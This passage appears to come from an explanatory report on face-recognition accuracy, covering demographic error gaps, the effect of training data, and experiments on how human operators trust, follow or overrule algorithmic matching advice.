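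Miss rates depended more on the photographs than on the people in them. Black people had the lowest miss rate in US mugshots, which were taken with equipment standardised to suit all skin tones, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others in lower-quality border photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underexposure of dark skin as one cause of extra misses. It attributes extra false matches to scores that are "displaced" for one group, which can happen when the training data includes too few people from that group.

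A small shift in one group's scores can greatly raise its false match rate. Suppose the threshold for database A is raised until only one in 1,000 different-person pairs is a false match. If one group's different-person curve is shifted 0.10 higher than everyone else's, that group's false match rate is about 18 times as high. With a threshold set for one in a million, it is nearly 90 times as high. Yet accuracy on a balanced test falls by less than one point in the one-in-1,000 case.

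Grother's slides show this effect in an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, for men aged 20 to 35 and at a single threshold. The overall target was one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. False matches occurred about once in 24,000 comparisons when both men were born in Poland, once in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam, and once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. When one man was from Ghana and the other from Poland, the rate was about one in a million or lower.

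The 2019 study cites work for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of people of the same age, sex and race had false match rates about 100 times as high as random pairs. A threshold set using random pairs is therefore too low for a database of people who resemble one another.

*Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024) reports a similar shift in scores. On every system in the study, photographs of two different people with Down syndrome received higher similarity scores than usual, so a standard threshold lets through more false matches. The authors do not expect more missed matches, but each pair of same-person photographs came from a single video, which makes those pairs unusually easy to match.

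Results on Racial Faces in the Wild, a 2019 test set, also suggest that the scores of same-person and different-person pairs become less separated. Accuracy is measured separately on difficult pairs of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The algorithms its creators tested made roughly twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones. Testers choose the best threshold for each group, as they do for Labeled Faces in the Wild, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap.

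Newer tests still show these differences. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results from March 2025 and found that the ten best algorithms had, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The top algorithm's false-match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

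Such extreme ratios are noisy because they compare small groups, and wrong names on visa photographs may add false matches in some countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face-recognition company, told the federation that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) summarises a study that also found lower accuracy for races underrepresented in an algorithm's training data, and found that algorithms frequently disagreed with each other.

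### How much larger training sets have repaired

Many of these problems have shrunk as developers have trained on larger and more varied collections. Dai and colleagues report that WebFace42M's creators compared it with MS1MV2, a smaller collection of 5.8 million photographs. On the creators' own test, training on WebFace42M instead of MS1MV2 cut misses from 9.88 to 2.98 percent at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

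Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken several years apart, to show how newer algorithms can restore the separation between same-person and different-person scores. With a 2014 algorithm from Cogent, a threshold loose enough to match the photographs would also have matched 48 percent of different-person pairs. With two recent algorithms, from Idemia and Paravision, such a threshold would match fewer than one in two million.

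Grother also placed his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten current algorithms. They found it from photographs taken between 2003 and 2021, including one with his face in shadow and one with his head turned 90 degrees. According to Grother, the remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. This test used only one man's photographs, but accuracy has also improved in NIST's larger tests. Between 2020 and 2025, the best miss rate fell about threefold in verification and fivefold in searches of mugshots, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

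Adding training photographs improves accuracy less as the collection grows. Balaban reproduces an experiment from the FaceNet paper in which the network recognised 76.3 percent of same-person pairs after training on 2.6 million photographs, 85.1 percent after 26 million and 86.2 percent after 260 million. A larger collection is also more likely to include people who appear in the test, so part of any gain may come from this overlap.

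There is good evidence that training on more varied photographs has reduced the loss of separation between same-person and different-person scores. The evidence that it has reduced misplaced thresholds is weaker, because the most accurate algorithms in 2025 had large differences between groups. The federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps in false matches by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had widened, even though its algorithms had become more accurate overall.

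## What an average accuracy says about one case

An accuracy figure is an average over many pairs of faces, but an operator decides about one pair at a time. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and the operator knows nothing else, 95 percent is the best estimate of the chance that its next answer is right. That estimate is too high for a pair that is difficult for the system and slightly too low for an easy pair.

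### Calibrated trust

The idea that trust should match ability comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

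People can rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, paper-mill workers rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In face matching, an operator relies too much when they accept a false match they could have caught, and too little when they overrule a correct answer. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a 2025 review of people working with AI systems found underreliance more common than overreliance.

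Calibrated trust in a particular system is different from a general willingness to trust machines. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of automation failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7 percent. So a police force can't find out whether its officers rely on an algorithm appropriately by asking how they feel about technology.

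Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how closely trust follows differences in a system's ability. An operator who gives every answer a 95 percent chance of being right may be correct about the average, but their trust has no resolution because it is the same for a clear passport portrait as for a pair of twins.

### One thousand cases

Suppose an algorithm and a person working alone each judge the same 1,000 pairs from one database. The numbers are invented.

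| Cases | Number | Algorithm right | Person alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 890 (98.9%) | 855 (95%) |
| Difficult | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 930 (93%) |

The difficult tenth of the cases contains 40 of the algorithm's 50 errors.

If half the cases were difficult, the algorithm's overall accuracy would be about 79 percent, even though its accuracy on each kind of pair hadn't changed. Each additional 10 difficult cases per 100 lowers the average by nearly four percentage points. An agency that sees its accuracy drop from 95 to 79 percent therefore can't tell from those two figures whether the software has got worse or the photographs have got harder.

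An operator who follows the algorithm on every pair gets 950 right, and one who ignores it gets 930. An operator who follows it on the easy pairs and uses their own judgement on the difficult ones gets 965 right, making 35 errors instead of the algorithm's 50.

Someone who knows only that the algorithm is 95 percent accurate on average has no reason to use their own judgement on difficult pairs. Even if they knew that they were right on 75 percent of difficult pairs, using their own judgement would seem to lower accuracy from 95 percent to 75 percent. They would also need to know that the algorithm is right on only 60 percent of those pairs.

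### Which cases reach the operator

Operators usually see a larger share of difficult cases than the average accuracy reflects, because many systems decide the clear cases automatically and refer the rest. Systems commonly refer pairs that score near the threshold, where a small change in the score would change the answer.

The bell curves for database A in the previous section show how strong the effect can be. The algorithm is 95 percent accurate with its threshold at 0.40.

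| Scores referred to the operator | Share of all pairs | Algorithm's accuracy on them | Its accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 to 0.425 | 5% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 11% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 25% | 82% | 99.5% |

With the narrowest band, the operator sees only pairs on which the algorithm is right 60 percent of the time, and the advertised 95 percent mostly describes pairs the operator never sees. A wider band brings in more easy pairs and more work. Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, found that when a system referred more cases, people told matches from mismatches better but had a higher workload, got through fewer cases and trusted the system less.

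Other ways of referring cases can have a more extreme effect. The imaginary passport gate described earlier was 95 percent accurate, but it was wrong about 99.8 percent of the travellers it sent to an officer. An officer who treated each rejection as 95 percent likely to be correct would suspect thousands of honest travellers. Deciding from experience that the gate was useless would also be a mistake, because it had stopped almost every impostor.

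In police searches, the operator sees the faces that the software rates as most similar to the suspect, so any wrong people shown are likely to be lookalikes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch such errors. They ran four commercial algorithms on nearly nine million pairs of different people, all in high-quality portraits, and chose pairs that the algorithms would falsely match at various thresholds. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person, without the algorithms' answers.

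The volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches that occur only at looser thresholds (between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000) and 21 percent of those that remain at stricter thresholds (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). A strict threshold removes the false matches that a person would have noticed anyway and leaves the convincing ones.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that this increases the risk in uses such as policing. The risk is higher for each false match that an officer sees, but fewer false matches get past review in total. At one false match in 1,000, a million comparisons produce 1,000 false matches, and about 90 would get past reviewers who performed as these volunteers did. At one in 100,000, there would be 10 false matches, and two or three would get past. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers used the hardest pairs at each level.

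The choice of algorithm mattered too. None of the four missed more than 1 percent of same-person pairs at any setting, but the share of the most convincing false matches that volunteers accepted ranged from about 17 percent for two of the algorithms to about 29 percent for another. A buyer comparing only the algorithms' error rates would have missed this difference.

### Recognising a difficult case

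The 965 correct answers depend on the operator knowing which 100 cases are difficult. In the example, an operator who spotted 70 of the 100 difficult pairs but also mistook 30 percent of the easy ones for difficult would gain nothing, because they would correct 10 or 11 errors on the difficult pairs and add as many on the easy ones.

There is some evidence that people's uncertainty and the software's scores can both help identify likely errors. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, tested two face-recognition networks on 5,460 pairs from the DemogPairs database. People then judged all 363 pairs that at least one network got wrong and 180 that both got right. They were less certain about the pairs that the networks had falsely matched, even when they answered correctly. Many of the networks' errors had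 scores near the threshold, so the software could have flagged them.

The researchers calculated the effect of having people review only a tenth of the pairs, starting with those on which the networks disagreed or scored near the threshold. This would correct 148 errors, compared with 27 without that ordering. They report that accuracy would rise about three percentage points from 93.5 percent. The 93.5 percent seems to count a pair as wrong if either network failed on it. The better network alone was right on 95.8 percent, so the gain over using that network would be less than one point.

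However, some difficult pairs score far from the threshold. Identical twins often score far above it, and two photographs of one person taken many years apart can score far below it. The system decides such pairs without referring them for review, and their scores make its decisions look confident.

An operator's own sense of difficulty may point to the wrong pairs. When Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues looked for pairs that made people unsure, for their study of advice, 63 of the 69 they found showed the same person. A false match between two very similar people may not feel difficult. In the same study, people judging hard pairs rated an aid that was right 5 percent of the time about as useful as one that was right 95 percent of the time. Displaying a number beside the answer may not be enough either. In *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*,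 Ng (2024) found that dissimilarity scores did not help people calibrate their trust when the system's answer was wrong.

### Whether people are better on the difficult pairs

In the example, the operator should take over only if they are right on more than 60 percent of the difficult pairs. In Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study, volunteers who judged the hard pairs without help were right on 57 percent. An operator with that accuracy who took over the difficult pairs would get 947 of the 1,000 right, three fewer than the algorithm.

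The comparison between people and software also changes when the algorithm does. In 2015, forensic examiners easily beat the algorithm on White and colleagues' difficult pairs. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested a deep network from 2015 on the same 84 pairs. The network scored 0.947, compared with 0.687 for the earlier algorithm and 0.5 for guessing. It also beat most of the 73 people in their data, who included 27 forensic examiners. The pairs were still difficult for people, but the advice to trust a person over the software on such pairs was already out of date.

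The case for human judgement is weaker still against the best current systems. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020), the best of six networks made 6 errors in 700 trials on four face-matching tests. People, averaged over many participants, recognised about 90 percent of matches at a false match rate of 10 percent. Phillips and colleagues report that machines now often perform at or near the top of the human range, even on very difficult tasks.

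People may still be better than algorithms at avoiding one kind of error and worse at avoiding the other. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers caught most of the false matches, but they recognised only 67 percent of the same-person pairs, all of which the algorithms had matched correctly at the strictest threshold. If such reviewers checked 1,000 declared matches, 990 of them correct, they would catch about 8 of the 10 false matches but reject about 327 true ones. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the researchers had picked the lowest-scoring true matches above that threshold, and the high share of different-person pairs may have made the volunteers expect mismatches. Even so, a person who reviews an accurate system can remove most of its false matches and make its overall accuracy much worse.

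Trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers, but many people who check faces at work have no such training, or no time to use it.

### Whether people and algorithms make the same errors

An operator who takes over the 100 difficult cases gets 75 right whether or not the algorithm fails on the same ones. The overlap in their errors matters when an agency uses disagreement as a warning. If the errors are independent, the operator and the algorithm are both wrong on 10 cases and disagree on 45, so a perfect third judge who looked only at the disagreements could raise the total correct to 90. If the algorithm also fails on all 25 cases that the operator gets wrong, the third judge can't raise the total above 75.

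The evidence suggests that people repeat few of the networks' false matches but more of their missed ones. In the comparison of the two networks with people, the networks falsely matched 126 pairs, and groups of three people got only 6 of these wrong. On same-person pairs, people's errors were concentrated on those the networks had missed, especially those missed by both networks. A second look by a person therefore protects better against a false accusation than against a missed suspect.

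That advantage may be shrinking. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21 percent of the most convincing false matches by commercial algorithms, against about 5 percent in the earlier comparison. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 21 percent comes from individuals looking at the hardest pairs and the 5 percent from averaged answers about every false match. But if better algorithms falsely match only people who look alike, people will make the same errors.

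When the errors differ, a person who is less accurate than the algorithm can still improve the result. Phillips and colleagues averaged each person's rating with the network's similarity score for the same pair, after putting both on the same scale. The average was generally more accurate than the network alone if the person's accuracy was no more than 0.092 below the network's 0.947. Averaging with less accurate people usually made the result worse. When the researchers combined each person with the network, mean accuracy rose to 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the network alone. Leaving out the people below the limit raised the mean to 0.969. The researchers chose the limit using the same data, so that gain is probably a little overstated.

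In that calculation, the people gave their ratings without seeing the network's score. Operators often see the system's answer before they give their own, and Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that this biases their judgement. The 75 percent in the example is the accuracy of a person working alone, who may do worse on the same pairs after seeing a wrong answer from the system.

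## How operators respond to a stated accuracy

An operator has to decide how much weight to give the system's answer, and its advertised accuracy may be the only information they have to judge it by. Kokje and colleagues tested whether a stated accuracy changes people's decisions. They asked 94 people, recruited at German universities, to judge 192 of the Glasgow and Arab pairs described earlier. People judged a quarter of the pairs alone. For the others, they also saw FaceNet's answer, and the researchers described the system as 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate, or of unknown accuracy.

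The participants believed they were working with three different algorithms, but all the answers came from the same one, which was right on 178 of the 192 pairs, or about 93 percent.

Advice made people more accurate when the researchers said it was 95 percent accurate or gave no figure. When they said it was 70 percent accurate, the gain fell just short of statistical significance. People's accuracy was highest when the researchers gave no figure, but it did not differ significantly among the three conditions.

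People who rely on the system to different degrees can have similar overall accuracy, because someone who follows it more closely does better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. The table separates these two cases and gives the chance that a typical person judged a typical pair correctly, calculated from the statistical model that Kokje and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| Stated accuracy | When FaceNet was right | When FaceNet was wrong |
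|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

People who saw the 95 percent figure seem to have followed the system a little more, whether it was right or wrong. The test of this overall pattern, called an interaction, was significant, because a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the stated figure made no difference. The separate comparisons gave weaker evidence. A gap at least as large as the one between 73 and 79 percent would arise by chance about one time in five, and a gap at least as large as the one-point gap in the other column about one time in 15.

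The experiment is some evidence that stating a system's accuracy changes how people use its advice. It does not establish how large the change is, or that a stated accuracy of 95 percent makes people accept more errors. Kokje and colleagues report the interaction as significant in their results but write in their discussion that they found no interaction.

The main weakness is that wrong advice was rare. Each person saw only three or four wrong answers under each stated accuracy, which gives about 330 judgements per condition on 14 pairs. An experiment this size could easily miss a real difference of six points.

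If the estimates in the table are right, the stated figure mattered little at FaceNet's real accuracy of 93 percent. A stated 70 percent would have lowered people's overall accuracy by less than half a point compared with a stated 95 percent. If the algorithm were right on only 60 percent of pairs and people used its answers in the same way, a stated 95 percent would lower their accuracy by about two points compared with a stated 70 percent, and by about three compared with no figure. Those losses are small, but the pairs were easy, and a typical person got about 92 percent of them right without help.

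### Real accuracy and difficulty

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, varied the accuracy of the advice people received from a simulated facial recognition system. Online volunteers in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with advice. The pairs came from the difficult test that White and colleagues had used with forensic examiners. The advice was right on 92.9 percent of pairs for one group and 54.8 percent for another. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told each group the exact figure. In the other, they told both groups only that the system would be right on "most" pairs.

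| System's real accuracy | What people knew | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | The exact figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | "Most" | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | The exact figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | "Most" | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The good system helped, but the poor one made no significant difference. Knowing a system's exact accuracy made no significant difference either. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people can judge, at least roughly, how accurate a system is while they use it.

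A simpler explanation for the poor system's results is that people shifted towards each answer by the same amount, whether it was right or wrong. When advice is right 55 percent of the time, nearly as many of these shifts are towards the wrong answer as the right one, so average accuracy hardly changes. A shift large enough to produce the 7.4-point gain with the good system would change accuracy by less than one point with the poor one, which fits the data. People may therefore have relied on both systems equally without noticing that one was bad.

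In their study of advice, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues varied the difficulty of the pairs as well as the system's accuracy, which they did not tell people. Each of their 320 online volunteers judged 30 pairs from either the Normal Set or the Hard Set. After each answer, most of them saw the system's suggestion with its similarity score and could change their answer. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of 20 people before and after they saw the suggestion.

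| System's accuracy | Normal Set, before and after | Hard Set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71%, 80% | 58%, 65% |
| 50% | 69%, 66% | 55%, 56% |
| 5% | 64%, 61% | 54%, 38% |

On the Normal Set, people who received almost entirely wrong advice mostly kept their own answers, and their scores fell by three points. On the Hard Set, the same advice lowered scores by 16 points, more than twice as much as a 95 percent accurate system raised them. Individual scores varied widely and the groups were small, so changes of one to three points mean little, but the 16-point loss is too large to dismiss.

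No real system is right on only 5 percent of all pairs, but its accuracy can fall close to that on a narrow group of pairs, as it did for the algorithms that accepted 98 percent of identical twins as the same person. People also find those pairs hard, and the experiment suggests that people are least able to resist bad advice on hard pairs.

A published figure may be a true average for one collection of photographs, but an operator who relies on it has to judge pairs from another. None of these experiments reproduced that situation exactly. The closest is another part of the same study, in which the system was 95 percent accurate for the first third of the pairs, 50 percent for the second and 5 percent for the last. On the Normal Set, the final answers of people who did not know about the change were four points less accurate than their first answers. People who saw a notice at each change,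 without being told whether the new system was better or worse, lost only one point. With 20 people in each group this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people carry over trust from a stretch of good advice.

### Following wrong answers

Fysh and Bindemann found a stronger effect of this kind. In each of their three experiments, 30 students compared 210 pairs of faces, each made up of a controlled photograph and a student identity photograph. Fifteen of the pairs showed different people. In the first two experiments, 60 percent of the labels were right, as described earlier, and the rest were wrong or "unresolved".

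In the first experiment, the researchers asked the students to ignore the labels. In the second, they asked them to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs the students judged correctly.

| Instruction | Kind of pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
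| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried. The labels affected them more when they tried to check the labels, as an operator at a passport gate does. A wrong label then left them with about a 50% chance of recognizing that two faces belonged to different people.

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the wrong labels from the first two thirds of the task and, in the first third, told the students after each answer whether they were right. They brought wrong labels back in the last third, where the students' accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. Good experience with the system, when it made no errors, had made its later errors more harmful. The 39-point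 figure is very imprecise because each student saw only one wrongly labeled different-person pair in that part. Across both kinds of pair, accuracy with wrong labels was significantly lower than in the first experiment but not significantly lower than in the second.

Fysh and Bindemann proposed that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-step scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. Labels of "same person" or "different people" appeared beside the faces regardless of whether they were correct, and half were wrong.

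When the label was "same person", volunteers accepted 25 percent of the different-person pairs and 72 percent of the same-person pairs. When it was "different people", they accepted 17 percent and 66 percent. The labels did not significantly change how well volunteers told the two kinds of pair apart, as distraction would have. They worked as if they moved each volunteer's threshold, so that "same person" made volunteers readier to accept any pair. In the middle of the scale, the effect was as large as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the two were the same person.

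The same study varied the supposed source of the labels, so that some volunteers believed a computer had made the earlier decision and others believed a person had. Before the task, 18 percent of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers. The labels nevertheless influenced both groups equally.

People may not correct enough of a system's obvious errors to outperform it, even though catching such errors is a common reason for having a person review the system. Carragher and Hancock tested this with two systems that were both 90.5 percent accurate. One was wrong only on pairs that at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly alone, and the other only on the pairs people found hardest. They predicted that people using the first system would correct its easy errors and so beat it, but these people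 reached only 82.9 percent, compared with 83.1 percent for people using the other system. A wrong answer from the system lowered people's accuracy even on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones.

### Rejecting right answers

People who follow too many of a system's wrong answers also fail to follow many of its right ones. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured both mistakes in the same people. They told 129 online volunteers in the United States, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3 percent of pairs. Each pair of photographs stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final one.

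Volunteers were right on 65.3 percent of pairs before they saw the system's advice and on 78.9 percent afterwards. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, only about half switched. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, about 31 percent switched if they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and about 45 percent if they had seen them for less time. So they were only slightly more likely to switch when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

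Volunteers relied on the system most when they were least sure, which is sensible, but they switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who had been guessing switched on 30 percent of pairs when the system was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had said "definitely" switched on about 7 percent in both cases. The pairs counted include those on which the volunteer already agreed with the system.

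Most of the remaining mistakes came from volunteers relying too little on the system. They made 10,062 final judgements and got about 2,120 wrong. The system gave wrong advice only 774 times, so in at least 1,350 cases, nearly two thirds of all the errors, a volunteer had seen the right answer and rejected it.

The table compares people with the systems that advised them. It includes an experiment by Carragher and Hancock with a more accurate system, and *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). In every case, people knew the system's true accuracy on the pairs they were about to judge.

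| Experiment | System alone | People before or without advice | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Hua and colleagues, two seconds | 92.3% | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| Hua and colleagues, five seconds | 92.3% | 65.5% | 79.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, ten seconds | 92.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |

The system's advice helped people in every experiment, most of all when they had the least time to look. But people with advice still scored 4 to 15 points below the system alone, so the average participant would have done better by accepting every answer. The operator in the earlier 1,000-case example did better than the algorithm only because they knew which cases to take over, which these volunteers didn't know.

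In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 30 of the 94 people were more accurate than FaceNet when its accuracy was stated as 95 percent, and 40 were when its accuracy was unknown. However, 30 people also beat it on the pairs they judged without advice. Much of this therefore comes from some people being very good at matching faces, or from luck on a block of 48 pairs.

Volunteers using the 54.8 percent accurate system outperformed it, judging about 74 percent of pairs correctly, but they had been just as accurate alone. In the experiments that measured people and system separately, no group using a system was on average more accurate than both the people alone and the system alone. Averaging people's independent ratings with the network's scores, however, can be more accurate than either.

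### Who gains from advice

Carragher and colleagues studied why some people use a face-recognition system's advice better than others. They recruited 160 Americans, told them the system was 95 percent accurate, and showed them three of its example answers, one of which was wrong. Before participants judged the face pairs that came with advice, the researchers asked them whether they trusted the system to help.

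The 130 people who said they did gained a median of 10 points from the advice, and the 30 who did not gained about 6. People also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability. The more their trust exceeded their confidence, the more they tended to gain, although the correlation was modest at 0.32. Their confidence had no significant relationship with how accurately they had just matched faces alone. On average they guessed they had been right on 64 percent of those pairs, but they had been right on 82 percent.

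People's predictions of their own accuracy were the clearest sign that they do not simply adopt a stated accuracy. When the researchers asked how accurate they expected to be with the system's help, the average answer was 81.5 percent, although everyone knew that accepting all the system's answers would give them 95 percent. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system. Most seem to have either expected to overrule correct answers or not considered what 95 percent meant for their own score. Their predictions were too low, since they reached 91.3 percent, and a few got every pair right.

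Trust helped here because the system was nearly always right. On pairs where it was right only 60 percent of the time, trusting people would probably accept more errors than sceptical ones. An agency that chose operators for their trust in automation could therefore improve its results on ordinary cases and worsen them on difficult ones. Calibrated trust would instead rise and fall with the system's accuracy on the pairs at hand.

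### Showing the similarity score

Many errors have scores near the threshold, so an operator who could see the score might know when to doubt the answer. Carragher and Hancock tried this with their 97.6 percent accurate system. They told people that the threshold was 0.50 and showed the score beside each answer. The system's two wrong answers had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any right answer. Accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.6 percent among people who saw the scores, a gain of about 10 points. People who saw only "same" or "different" gained 8 points, and the difference between the two gains was not significant.

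In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 online volunteers a percentage similarity beside FaceNet's answer for half of 160 face pairs. Volunteers were about one point more accurate with the percentage, and all of that gain came from pairs on which FaceNet was right. When FaceNet was wrong, the fitted model implies that a typical person judged about 70 percent of pairs correctly without the percentage and about 64 percent with it. Neither the gain nor this drop was significant. People also chose "definite" answers more often when they saw the percentage. Most of FaceNet's errors had scores near the threshold, so the percentage could have warned people that the answer was uncertain, but they did not use it that way.

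The scale may be part of the problem. To make the scores easier to read, the researchers converted FaceNet's distances into similarity percentages. For example, a distance of 0.75 became 25 percent. FaceNet classified any pair with a distance above 0.40 as a mismatch, so a pair needed a similarity of at least 60 percent to match. Someone who did not know this could read 59 percent as "probably the same person" when FaceNet had classified the pair as a mismatch.

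*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested how well volunteers in London judged pairs of faces when shown a network's scores or only its answers. The 160 pairs reflected the city's ethnic mix, and only 16 showed different people. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the threshold was 0.5. Volunteers were equally accurate with either kind of advice, but none was as accurate as the network, which was right on every pair. When shown only the answers, they were more inclined to say "match" and were too confident on difficult pairs.

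These results suggest that a score can temper people's confidence when it replaces the answer, but makes them more confident in the answer when it appears beside it. This would explain why scores helped only when the system was right in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. This interpretation rests on comparing studies with different faces and volunteers, so it needs a direct test. Scores never reliably helped people catch wrong answers, which agrees with Ng's finding about dissimilarity scores.

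### Passport staff and candidate lists

Few of these experiments involved people who match faces for a living. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) ran one that did, as described by Carragher and Hancock and by Fysh and Bindemann. Staff who review passport applications use software that compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, to catch people applying under a second identity. In the experiment, commercial software searched millions of photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant.

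When the right person was among the eight faces in a list, participants picked them out only 45 percent of the time. When the person was absent, participants rejected all eight only 45 percent of the time. Passport staff who used face-recognition software in their daily work made errors on more than half the lists, as students did.

The software could reliably find the right person among more than a million faces, so human review caused most of the errors. Even if the software put the right person in the list 99 percent of the time, the whole process would find that person in only about 45 percent of cases with reviewers this accurate. When the list didn't include the right person, reviewers would pick a stranger more than half the time. Reviewing a list is harder than judging one pair because the wrong faces are lookalikes, as in police searches.

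A longer list is more likely to contain the right person but may lead reviewers to make more errors. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew. In the South Wales trial, the police list had 200 candidates, 25 times as many as the list that White, Dunn and colleagues used.

### Volunteers, planted errors and rare impostors

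Most of the evidence comes from students and paid online volunteers, who risked nothing by being wrong, whereas a border officer's mistakes have consequences and the officer may watch as many as seven gates at once. Professional status alone probably doesn't change the results much. In an earlier study that Carragher and Hancock describe, passport officers were on average no better at matching unfamiliar faces than untrained people, and individual officers scored between 57 and 95 percent. Months of work with one system might make a larger difference, because an operator could learn where it fails, but these experiments lasted less than an hour and, with few exceptions, didn't tell people whether their answers were right.

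The researchers also created many of the systems' errors. The network in Carragher and Hancock's experiments classified all 168 pairs correctly, so in most of the experiments they reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. Hua and colleagues did the same with the same network. Howard and colleagues, and Fysh and Bindemann, assigned wrong labels regardless of how alike the faces were, so some of the errors fell on pairs that a good algorithm would never get wrong. Such errors should be easier to notice than real ones. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to be less accurate on pairs with scores near the network's threshold. The tendency was strong for same-person pairs (a correlation of 0.56) and weak for different-person pairs. The experiments with random labels may therefore make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

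Kokje and colleagues avoided this problem by using FaceNet's own answers, including its real errors. But realistic systems make few errors, so an experiment that uses them has little data on the cases that matter. Hua and colleagues had the same difficulty. They expected volunteers to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, and the results pointed that way but were not significant. Each volunteer saw only two wrong answers at each viewing time.

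In most of these tests, half the pairs showed different people, but impostors are rare at a border. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people without advice missed about a quarter of different-person pairs when these made up 50 percent of the test, and nearly half when they made up 10 percent. Kokje and colleagues tested for this effect in people who were given advice, with different-person pairs making up 50, 10 or 5 percent of the test. Accuracy did not change significantly, but people became readier to answer "match" when different-person pairs were rare. Each volunteer saw only four such pairs at the 10 percent setting and two at the 5 percent setting, so the experiment can't rule out that operators with a good system miss more impostors when they rarely meet one.

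## Measuring accuracy where the system is used

An agency can measure its system's accuracy on its own cases only by testing it on people whose identities it already knows. Daily use doesn't show how accurate the system is, and few agencies have published field tests. In *Biometric Identification Technologies*, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that face recognition had become more accurate but that there were still gaps in knowledge about its real-world performance.

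### Why police use gives no accuracy figure

Counting a system's errors requires knowing who is in each photograph, which the police don't know when they search. According to Noyes and Hill, the few published reports often treat the reviewing officer's judgment of a match as the truth. The system then looks better than it is when an officer accepts a false match, and worse when an officer rejects a true one. If the system fails to flag a wanted person, the miss usually goes unrecorded because there is no match for an officer to review.

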